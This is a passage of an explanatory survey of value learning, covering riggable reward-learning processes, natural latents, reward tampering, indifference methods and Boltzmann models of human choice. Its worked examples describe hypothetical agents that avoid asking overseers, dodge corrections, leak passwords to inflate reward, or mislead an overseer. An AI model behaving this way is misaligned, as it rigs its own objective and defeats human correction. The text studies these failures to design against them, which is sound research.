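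This map works like de Blanc's φ, except that each hypothesis includes its own map from the start, so learning never causes an ontological crisis. However, the coarse model can never change. If it contains ghosts, every hypothesis the person can entertain must include some arrangement of matter that counts as a happy ghost.

The reviewer also took up a point from Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, that the machine should use the person's prior as well as their utility function. Otherwise the machine might act on beliefs that the person has no reason to accept, and switching it on would be irrational from the person's point of view. Using the person's prior wouldn't require the machine to share their mistakes, because people often trust other judgements above their own. A father who feels his daughter's forehead will believe the thermometer if its reading differs from what he felt.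 He doesn't need to understand fever as well as the thermometer's maker to have reason, given his own beliefs, to trust it. Similarly, a machine could use a model far better than the person's, as long as the person would have grounds to think that it tracks the things they care about.

The reviewer argued that a machine with the same prior and goals as a person who already acts sensibly can still do better than that person, because it can see and do different things. It can use a powerful computer, for example, so extra intelligence counts as a better tool for an agent with the person's beliefs.

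In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel developed a theory in which even the kind of physical state can differ between hypotheses. The hypotheses share a list of computations, and a mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which of these a given universe runs. An agent can then locate itself in a universe by the computation it performs, whatever that universe is made of. Kosoy has since proposed also using the theory to identify a machine's user, by looking for agents whose actions led to the machine's existence. A mathematical definition would then replace the name and photograph that Hibbard used.

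### Recovering what a person values from their own features

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, wrote down a person's ontology explicitly. The person judges a piece of behaviour by a set of features. Each feature is present to some degree, and the person likes or dislikes it by some amount. The value of a behaviour x is

G(x) = Σ_ω λ(x, ω) · R(ω)

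where ω runs over the features, λ(x, ω) is the degree to which x really has feature ω, and R(ω) is the weight the person gives it. But people score what they believe they are looking at. Their score for x uses the same weights with ε(x, ω), the degree to which they think the feature is present. The machine knows λ, ε and the scores, and has to find R.

In their example, a child named Alice scores four stories. Her beliefs about the stories are correct.

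| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is an equation. Stories 2 and 4 give a weight of 2 for non-linear telling and −1 for moral lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. Four scores are enough to predict how much Alice will like any other story.

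In another example, a person scores four pieces of computer code, and one of the features is a security vulnerability. One piece has a vulnerability, but the person doesn't notice it. Because they never believed a vulnerability was there, their scores are consistent with any weight on that feature. A utility function that rewards vulnerabilities fits the scores exactly as well as the true one. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a vulnerability that the person does notice, determines the weight, even though they still miss the other one.

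Lang and Forré proved the general rule. Each behaviour has one row of numbers for its true features and another for the features the person believes they see. If every true row is a weighted sum of believed rows, the scores determine the value of every behaviour. A person can therefore misjudge many things and still supply enough information, provided the machine has an accurate model of how they misjudge them.

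Designers don't have a list of a person's features, let alone of their false beliefs. Lang and Forré showed that the machine can use its own features if some linear translation turns them into the person's, both for what really happened and for what the person believes happened. Nobody has to know the translation. The machine finds weights on its own features that reproduce the person's scores, then applies those weights to the features of what really happened. Lang and Forré suggested taking the machine's features from the internal activity of a large AI model, since researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in such activity.

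The believed features would require the AI model to miss what the person misses. They suggested instructing it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They described this part as speculative and did not test it. A large model also has very many internal features, so determining all the weights may take a large number of varied judgements.

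Whether the proposal answers the pointers problem depends on λ. The formula assumes that each of the person's features is present in each behaviour to some definite degree, whether or not anyone can measure it. That is reasonable for vulnerabilities in code, but there is no such number for the happiness of ghosts, and the theory provides no way to assign one.

### When a concept must carry over

Some human concepts should be safer than others, because any good model of the world will contain them in some form. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) found an exact condition for this. Alice and Bob each have a model that assigns the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each model has its own latent variable that explains what the observations have in common, so once you know that variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice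 can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing anything else about his model.

Alice can be certain that Bob's variable determines hers exactly when she could work out the value of her variable from either observation alone. If she could, her variable is part of what X₁ and X₂ have in common. Bob's variable accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine hers. If X₁ alone is not enough to work out her variable, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since once he knows X₁ it gives no further information about X₂. His variable would then not determine hers, so she cannot be certain.

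They called a variable that meets the condition a natural latent. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so you can learn it by measuring either part, and once you know it, knowing the details of one part doesn't help you predict the other. This helps de Blanc's agent with its thermostat. Its quantum model may have no atoms, but if the model explains what distant parts of the gas have in common, it must contain something that determines the temperature. The results also hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

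Wentworth and Lorell took it as established that concepts largely converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings beforehand. Researchers have also found human concepts inside neural networks and successfully joined parts of separately trained networks.

But a natural latent doesn't always exist, and many things that people value are poor candidates. A smile isn't enough to tell whether someone is happy, and neither is a cheerful voice on the telephone. A year of their life might be enough, and so might the following year, if their happiness lasts. Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that some function turns the machine's variables into the person's concept. The designer still has to find that function, or a kind of feedback that identifies it.

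## When the agent's actions can change what it learns to want

Suppose two booking assistants ask a traveller, "Money or time?" The first treats the answer as evidence about a preference the traveller already had. The second treats whatever the traveller answers as the objective. If the question is neutral, both will book the same ticket. But suppose they can instead ask a leading question that makes almost everyone answer "time". The first has no reason to ask it, because an answer that nearly everyone gives carries almost no information about the traveller's preference. The second can use it to pick its own objective, and will do so if "time" is easier to score well on.

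The forum essay *rigging is a form of wireheading* describes the same fault in a bot that guards the private part of a forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, and it checks this by asking for the password, "Fidelio". It can earn more reward by telling users the password when it asks for it.

### The premise missing from Dewey's footnote

A standard result supports part of Dewey's claim, which he made in a footnote, that an agent whose P2 obeys the axioms of probability cannot purposely shift the probability of a utility function. Suppose the agent has settled on a policy π, which is a rule for choosing its actions. Averaging over all the histories that could follow gives

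Σ_H P1(H | π) · P2(U | H) = P(U | π)

P(U | π) is the probability the agent now assigns to U, given that it will follow π. Some observations would raise this probability and others would lower it, but the agent can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

However, the agent chooses π, and the axioms allow P(U | π) to vary with π. The forum bot may expect one user in ten to have a right to enter if it keeps quiet about the password, but nearly all of them to have one if it gives the password away. Its probabilities obey the axioms under either policy. Dewey's claim therefore also requires that P(U | π) not depend on π. This holds if U is a fact that the agent's actions can't affect and P2 is the posterior probability of that fact.

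*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows what an agent may do without this premise. The agent in its example gives a probability of 0.5 to each of two goals, baking cakes and killing people. It can make either one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the utility function that values it. It knows that its programmers will say "cake" if it asks them. If it asks, it will bake a cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask. Like the sandwich drone, this agent scores each plan with the probabilities it would have at the end. This doesn't prevent it from choosing the killings, because it can keep its probabilities at 0.5 by not asking.

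Armstrong proposed a rule he called conservation of expected ethics, under which no action may change the expected probability of any utility function. If an agent obeys the rule and knows its programmers would answer "cake", it must already give "cake" a probability of 1, so it gains nothing by not asking.

*Value learners & wireheading* suggests a quick test for this kind of fault, which is to imagine that the agent has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing the button has positive expected utility, the design has a problem, even if the agent's only task is to flag pictures of the digit 9.

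### Asking the mother or the father

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such agents. Its main example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which career the child learns to want. Banking is easier to do well in, so a child who learns to want banking gets a reward of 10, and a child who learns to want medicine gets 1.

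In their theory, a learning process is any rule that gives a probability P(R | H) to each reward function R after each complete history H. The child's rule is always to believe whichever parent answers. Whether this is a good way to learn depends on the child's prior over possible worlds, where a world μ determines what each parent would say.

| The child's prior | Asking the mother | Asking the father | The process is |
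|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Even chance of either answer | Even chance of either answer | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Even chance of either answer | Even chance of either answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

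A process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each world, and the agent learns about reward functions only by learning which world it is in:

P(R | H) = Σ_μ η(R | μ) · P(μ | H)

η does not depend on the agent's actions. When the parents agree, η gives banking a probability of 1 in the world where both would say "banker", and medicine a probability of 1 in the other. The agent can find out which world it is in by asking either parent.

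A process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols, for any history h so far, the sum

Σ_H P(H | h, π) · Σ_R P(R | H) · R

must be the same for every policy π. The inner sum blends the candidate reward functions in proportion to their probabilities, and the outer sum averages the blends over the histories that could follow. If all four combinations are equally likely, either parent leads to an even blend of banker and doctor, so the process is unriggable. The child's expected reward is 5.5 whichever parent it asks.

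No η can produce this process, though. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child hears "banker" from the mother, this world and the one where both would say "banker" are equally likely, and the child is certain about banking, so η must give banking a probability of 1 in both worlds. But if the child hears "doctor" from the father, then by the same reasoning η must give medicine a probability of 1 in the world where the parents disagree, which contradicts the probability of 1 for banking there.

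If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. Asking the mother brings a reward of 10, and asking the father brings 1. The child learns nothing from the answer and chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

### What an unriggable process still allows

An agent can exploit a process that is unriggable but influenceable. Armstrong and colleagues imagined an agent that plays white in a chess game if a coin lands heads, and black if it lands tails. It earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse its reward function, so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half after the reversal, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward function and then plays to lose.

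Armstrong had found a similar gap in his own rule in 2015. Suppose the cake-or-death agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and will learn which is easy before it chooses. Making three of the easy one gives it an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will make one of whichever is hard and score 1, so it avoids the source. Yet cake and death each keep a probability of 0.5, so the agent has not broken the rule. Armstrong therefore required expected probabilities to stay the same given any fact, such as "cake is easy". He didn't know how to build an agent that meets this requirement, and he thought the requirement might be too strict to be useful.

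Despite these examples, Armstrong and colleagues proved that being unriggable and being uninfluenceable are nearly equivalent. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps over a larger set of worlds, that predicts the same observations and gives the same blended reward function after every history. An agent has the same best policy with either process.

The equivalent process may have a strange η. For the child with four equally likely worlds, one that works is

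- both parents would say "banker": 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor
- the parents would disagree: 0.5 × banker + 0.5 × doctor
- both parents would say "doctor": 1.5 × doctor − 0.5 × banker

If the child hears "banker" from the mother, the average of the first two lines equals the banker reward function, as it should. But few parents who recommend banking want their child to lose points for succeeding in medicine. For the chess agent, the proof treats the toss after a reversal and the toss without one as tosses of two unrelated coins. The agent still plays to lose, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an unriggable process is safe.

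*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* calls processes that are unriggable but still influenceable unstable, because they generally become riggable once the agent can get extra information. If the child overhears that the mother favours banking, for example, asking her brings 10 for certain, while asking the father still brings 5.5 on average. The child can then rig the process by asking her.

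### Accepting a certain loss

A rigging agent may also choose an action that is worse by every objective it might end up with. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that it loses 1 point for asking the mother under either reward function. Asking the mother is then worth 9 by the banker's reward function and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1. But the child scores each action by the reward function that action leads to, so it compares 9 for the mother with 1 for the father and asks the mother.

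Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss of this kind when it follows its best policy. A riggable process may not lead to such a loss with the present reward functions, but there is always some relabelling under which it can. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others, so that any blend of the old functions becomes the same blend of the new ones. Being riggable is therefore a fault in the learning process itself, even if it causes no such loss with the present reward functions.

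### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues proposed a remedy that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. They explained it with an envelope much like Bostrom's. The agent can't change its goal if the goal is defined as what was written on the paper inside at a fixed past moment. The goal can also refer to the future, if the designer defines it as what somebody would have written in the next hour if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

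In general, the designer chooses a default policy π₀, and the agent learns what the original process would have concluded under that policy:

η(R | μ) = Σ_H P(H | π₀, μ) · P(R | H)

The agent's real actions don't appear on the right-hand side.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid. The agent starts one square east of the father and two squares west of the mother. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for the money, the doctor's gives 1 for the stethoscope, and every move costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent keeps equal weight on both reward functions. The default policy is to walk east to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. They trained a standard agent and a counterfactual agent with Q-learning, a common trial-and-error method, and ran each set-up 1,000 times.

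| What the agent believes | Best policy of the standard agent | Value by its own estimate | Value by the mother's answer | Value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
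| The parents agree | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to hear it before it can value the money fully. Its detour is another certain loss, of 0.4 under both reward functions. In the second row, it avoids asking for the same reason as the cake-or-death agent. In the third, it asks the father because he is nearer, and the mother would have disagreed with him half the time.

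The counterfactual agent's advantage depends partly on how the experiment defines a correct answer. If the default policy had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been correct, and the standard agent in the third row would have scored the full 5.2. The experiment shows that the remedy prevents manipulation, but it does not establish that the mother's answer about careers is right.

### Following the arrows

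A causal diagram can show whether an agent might have a reason to interfere with its objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the ones it affects, and special symbols for the agent's decisions and its reward. An agent can have a reason to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from a decision, through that variable, to the reward. Even with such a path, the agent may have no incentive to control the variable.

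Their example is an agent in a grid whose user wants diamonds, although its initial reward function favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent walks past. The agent can also step on squares that switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard reinforcement learner sets both to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges plans by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour, avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues considered two designs in which no path runs through the agent's objective:

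1. A direct learner treats the true reward function as a hidden fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it. If it knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then collects diamonds.

2. A counterfactual learner predicts how the user would have set the reward function under a safe default policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then collects diamonds too.

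Both designs supply the premise missing from Dewey's footnote. Under some further assumptions, an agent with either design has no reason to influence the user's feedback except to make it more informative. This incentive is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues noted that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user by force.

If the diagram omits an arrow, the influence that arrow would represent must also be absent in the real world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward training to training a bear cub by rewarding it with fish, which may stop working when the grown bear realizes how strong it is. Standard theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, but the computer that stores a general-purpose agent's rewards is part of that environment.

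Shortening the agent's planning also removes a path. The agent in *MONA* (2025) optimizes one step at a time, for an immediate reward and an overseer's approval. By the same test, it has no incentive to control later states and rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control them all. The MONA agent may still have an incentive to control the approval for its current step, so it could try to mislead the overseer about that step.

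### Paying the agent not to mind

Armstrong's 2015 paper also includes a design that leaves the agent able to influence its objective but makes this unprofitable. When the agent switches from utility function u to v, its new utility becomes

v − E(v | switch) + E(u | no switch)

Suppose an agent pursues utility function u until a switch, and v afterwards. It would expect 10 by u without the switch, and 4 by v after it. Its utility after switching is v − 4 + 10, so it expects 10 either way, and it neither resists the switch nor tries to bring it about. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents several methods of this kind, which work even if the designer doesn't otherwise fully understand what the agent's reward implies.

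Indifference has drawbacks, some of which Armstrong acknowledged. The agent has no incentive to learn its future values, and it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its present values. It may also build other agents that lack the mechanism for updating values, or fail to maintain its own.

### What the remedies ask of the designer

To make a process uninfluenceable, the designer needs η, a map from every possible world to an objective or a set of probabilities over objectives. Counterfactual learning generates η from a learning process and a default policy, but the designer has to choose both and can choose badly. For example, if nobody turns the agent on, nobody may write anything in the envelope. The map must also specify which preferences count if the agent can change the person's own. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers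 this problem. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that a process such as "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent". Hibbard had the same problem with finding John Smith in a learned model.

A counterfactual agent may also ignore real corrections. Suppose an assistant books a terrible hotel and the traveller complains. Without the assistant there would have been no booking and no complaint, so an agent that learns only from what would have happened without it would disregard the complaint.

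People usually want to be able to correct a system after they start using it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests continually updating an agent's reward function as the agent interacts with its designer and environment, because a good one is hard to specify in advance. But Armstrong and colleagues warned that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, which continual updating was meant to spare them. Armstrong and colleagues left open whether a process could be almost unriggable and still easy to modify.

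Direct learning lets the agent use real corrections, but the designer has to specify the likelihood by hand, as with Dewey's P2. Everitt and colleagues noted that a counterfactual agent can instead learn from experience how people update its reward function, provided they would update it the same way under the default policy.

The likelihood also has to allow for feedback that the agent has corrupted. In 2016, Everitt and Hutter had dealt with this by restricting the actions of their agent, which trusted every reward. The agent predicts its reward once from what its sensor will report and once from what its candidate utility functions imply. If it rigs the sensor to report a win at chess every time, the first prediction is close to 1, while the second is usually much lower. The agent may take only actions for which the two predictions agree, which removes its incentive to rig the sensor.

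Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had suggested deriving the likelihood of feedback that consists of a person's actions from a model of someone who usually, but not always, chooses the better option. Everitt and colleagues objected that this model doesn't cover tampered feedback, because corrupted choices may not resemble those of a person pursuing a goal.

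## The Boltzmann model of noisy human choice

The trip-booking assistant assumed, without explanation, that a traveller who values time pays for express delivery with probability 0.8, and one who values money does so with probability 0.2. Most research on learning from human behaviour calculates such probabilities with a single formula, based on the assumption that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes, and make fewer as more is at stake.

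If a person with objective θ chooses from a set of options C, the formula gives option c the probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β · U(c, θ)) / Σ_c′ exp(β · U(c′, θ))

where c′ runs over all the options in C. U(c, θ) is the value of c to that person, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably they choose the better option. The formula has the same form as Boltzmann's law for the energies of particles in a gas, which explains its name.

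With two options, the gap between their values determines the choice probabilities for a given β. Suppose express delivery is worth 1 more than standard delivery to a traveller who values time, and 1 less to a traveller who values money. At β = 1.39, exp(β) is about 4, so each traveller chooses the better option four times as often as the worse one, which gives the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. If the gap were 3, they would choose the better option 64 times as often, with a probability of 0.985.

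At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity they stop making mistakes. A negative β describes somebody who tends to pick the worse option. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

### How much one choice counts

β determines how much the agent learns from each choice. Each express order raises the odds that the traveller values time by a factor of exp(β). If the odds start even, one order makes them 4 to 1 at β = 1.39. At β = 5, it makes them 148 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.993.

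Suppose the designer sets β to 5, but the traveller's real β is 1.39, so one order in five is a slip. If the first order is a slip, the assistant becomes 99.3% sure of the wrong objective. The next order will probably be correct and bring the odds back to even, but by then the assistant may have booked the trip. If the designer had set β to 1.39, the assistant would have needed four matching orders in a row to become that sure.

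If β is too low, the assistant learns too little from each order. At β = 0.1, one order raises the probability only from 0.5 to 0.525, and the assistant needs 14 of them to reach 0.8.

### Where the formula comes from

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists reached the formula by different routes. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed as an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what else is available. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976), a survey of the field, explains the axiom. If someone takes the train four times as often as the flight, they will still do so when a coach is also available. It follows that each option has a positive weight, and that people choose options with probabilities proportional to their weights. Setting the weight to exp(β · U) is a further assumption.

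The economists' route starts from an idea of the psychologist Louis Thurstone. A person's valuation of each option fluctuates, and they pick whichever option they value most at that moment. The momentary value of c is U(c) + ε(c), where ε is random noise. McFadden reported that, if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, they produce the exponential formula exactly when

P(ε < y) = exp(−exp(−y))

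up to a choice of scale. He called this a Weibull distribution, but the usual name today is the Gumbel distribution. Thurstone himself had used normal noise, which leads to a slightly different curve. The difference matters most for blunders. If a designer scales both kinds of noise to give 0.8 at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 3 a person with Gumbel noise chooses wrongly about once in 65 times, and a person with normal noise about once in 170. An agent that assumes normal noise will therefore read more into a single bad blunder.

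Economists like this derivation because the same mathematics describes a crowd of people who never make mistakes but have different tastes. Either description works for predicting how many people will take the train, but an assistant needs to know which is true. It should disregard variation caused by one traveller's slips, but if the variation comes from several travellers with different tastes, the minority's choices were right for the people who made them.

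Under both kinds of noise, a person also has to choose even when they can hardly tell two options apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares random utility with a model in which a person may call two options incomparable if their values differ by less than some threshold. An agent with this model can learn from "I can't decide" that the gap is small.

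The third way to derive the model, maximum entropy, comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about from the routes they take, and described each route by features such as its miles of interstate and number of left turns. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average features, so the researchers chose the one with the greatest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

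*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a version for a single choice. Suppose a designer knows only that a person falls short of the best option by ε on average. The Boltzmann formula gives the most even distribution with that average shortfall, and a larger ε means a smaller β. The traveller with β = 1.39 picks the option worth 1 less in one choice out of five, so their ε is 0.2.

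Jeon and colleagues argued that the formula therefore adds no other assumptions about the person. That is reasonable if the average shortfall is all the designer knows. But in the most even distribution, the probability of a mistake depends only on the size of its shortfall, so a designer who uses that distribution as a likelihood assumes that people's mistakes have no other pattern.

The formula did well on the taxi data. Ziebart and colleagues had GPS records of 25 drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the model to a fifth of the usable trips and used it to predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver actually took, compared with 72.4% for a method that always predicts the fastest route.

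### Reading other behaviour as a choice

People reveal what they want in many ways besides picking from a list. Jeon and colleagues showed that the same formula can handle a wide range of them. The designer has to specify the options the person could have chosen and a grounding function, which maps each option to something the robot might do. For example, the robot can't directly calculate the value of a person pressing its off switch, so the function maps the press to the robot stopping where it is. The robot can then compare the value of stopping with the value of carrying on.

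| What the person does | Options they are taken to have had | What the options stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two behaviours | The two behaviours | The behaviours themselves |
| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | The demonstrations themselves |
| Pushes a robot arm aside | Every push they could have given | The arm's path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or leaving it alone | Stopping there or carrying on |
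| Gives an instruction | Every instruction within the robot's domain | All behaviours that fit the instruction, with equal probability |
| Rewards or punishes the robot | Reward or punishment | For reward, what the robot did; for punishment, what the person had expected |
| Writes a reward function | Every function they might have written | How the robot behaves with it in training |

The denominator of the formula includes the options the person rejected, and these can change what the choice implies about the person's objective. For example, a robot that never moves obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water". But someone who wanted the robot to stay still could have said so, which makes it less likely that the instruction meant that.

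The robot combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods, which assumes that the pieces are independent once the objective is known. Each kind of evidence can have its own β. In a simulation, Jeon and colleagues let a robot ask for whichever kind of feedback would narrow down the objective fastest. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for settling details. They also suggested treating a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give as evidence. For example, switching a robot off instead of correcting it is a sign of how badly it was doing.

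The designer also has to get the option set right. Booking the train when the flight is available is evidence that a traveller values money, but if the flight had sold out and the train was the only way to travel, the booking is no evidence about their preferences. Jeon and colleagues warned that a designer who has to guess the options may guess wrong, and that the robot may then infer a worse objective.

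Even with the right list of routes, the designer must decide whether to model people as choosing whole routes or one turning at a time. Ziebart and colleagues described three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same turning. If a driver compares whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses at each junction, the two routes that share a turning have a probability of one quarter each, and the third has one half. On the taxi data, the whole-route model matched 78.8% of the distance and the turn-by-turn model 77.3%. Ziebart and colleagues had also restricted the whole-route model to reasonably good paths, partly to save computing time.

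### A written reward function as evidence

Treating a written reward function as a choice is useful because designers overlook things. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who builds a robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She writes a reward function with this terrain in mind and tests it there. The robot then meets lava, which she never thought about. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

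Their robot treats the function as evidence about the true objective θ instead, with the likelihood

P(written function | θ) ∝ exp(β · E[value by θ of the behaviour it produces in training])

The training world has no lava, so objectives that differ only in whether they penalize, ignore or reward lava give the same value to the robot's behaviour there and get the same likelihood. The robot learns how Alice feels about grass but keeps its prior about lava, even though her function contains a definite score for it.

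This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. If the robot averages over objectives, as in the trip example, and its prior for lava is balanced between equal rewards and penalties, the rewards and penalties cancel out and it treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of objectives from its posterior and plan for the worst of them. In their simulated maps, about one square in 20 was lava, and this robot drove into it less often than one that took Alice's function literally. The task was harder when Alice had written her function in terms of a terrain classifier's labels, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target.

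A robot that plans for the worst case would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. It also needs a baseline to compare rewards with, because adding a constant to an objective can change which plan has the best worst case, even though it doesn't change which plan has the best average. The researchers tried several baselines and found that the average features of the robot's behaviour in training worked best, though they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

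Computing the likelihood also requires comparing Alice's function with all the others she might have written, and working out how the robot would behave with each. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which builds on this method, assumes that the set of possible functions is known. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' shortcuts avoids the comparison and gives β a concrete meaning. The robot works out how it would behave with Alice's function, then treats this behaviour as if she had demonstrated it β times, with a higher β if it trusts her more as a designer.

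### Near-identical options

Luce's axiom fails when some of the options are nearly the same. Textbooks usually illustrate this with a red bus and a blue bus, but McFadden used a pony and two bicycles. Suppose people choose equally often between a pony and a bicycle. If the shop adds a second bicycle in another colour, the pony should keep about half the buyers and the bicycles should share the rest. The Boltzmann model instead gives each option a third. McFadden traced the objection to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960.

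The same problem affects an agent that learns from choices. Suppose a booking site lists one train and nine flights that leave a few minutes apart, and β is 1.39 as before. If the traveller books the train, the agent's probability that they value money rises from 0.5 to 0.92, compared with 0.8 if the site had listed only one flight. If they book one of the flights, the probability that they value time rises only to 0.58. The traveller's wishes and the real decision, whether to fly or take the train, are the same however many flights are listed.

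A different noise curve won't solve this. McFadden explained that no formula can if it uses only the average value of each option and not how similar the options are. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the axiom's consequence "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and let the noise be correlated between options. A buyer's mood for a bicycle then raises the value of both bicycles.

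In robotics the options are often paths, and almost every path has countless near-copies. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed dividing each path's weight by its total similarity to all the available paths:

P(c | θ) ∝ exp(U(c, θ)) / Σ_c′ s(c, c′)

where s is large when two paths have similar features. Applied to the booking site, this would make the nine flights count as roughly one, and booking the train would give 0.8 again.

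In a test of the new model, people chose a path around an obstacle. When one path went left and one went right, 47.5% chose left. A separate group of 37 people saw two extra paths on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of this group would go left, and the new model predicted 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, but the group was too small to show that the new model is exactly right.

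In another experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm to show it how to carry a mug of coffee, for instance without passing over a laptop. A computer can't list every path the arm might take, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. With small samples, the Boltzmann model's conclusions from a single demonstration depended heavily on which paths were in the sample. In the laptop task, the similarity model's conclusions were steadier for samples of up to 100 paths, and the difference disappeared at 300. But when Bobu and colleagues pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was steadier. The similarity model also requires the designer to decide which features make two paths alike.

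### Mistakes with a pattern

Someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop makes the same mistake thousands of times. The Boltzmann formula treats each cigarette as an independent choice that is probably right, so an agent that uses it will soon be certain that the person wants to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman used this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) to argue that the likelihood should model such repeated mistakes.

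They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth 110 / 2 = $55 to them today. If the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, the same person plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 they change their mind and take the $100.

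In their test of a model that includes temptation, a simulated person walks through a small town to lunch. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A consistent planner would be unlikely to take her route to either place. Beth expects the doughnuts to tempt her, so she takes a longer route to the café. The model allows for both kinds of person. Given data in which one person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once by the longer route, it put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A model without temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts.

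Evans and colleagues then asked 50 people the same question, and 54% said the café. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this is consistent with an even split. The experiment shows that people don't simply count visits, but it measures what observers infer, not what the walker wants. The designer also decided in advance that the patient preference is the real one and the impulse is the error.

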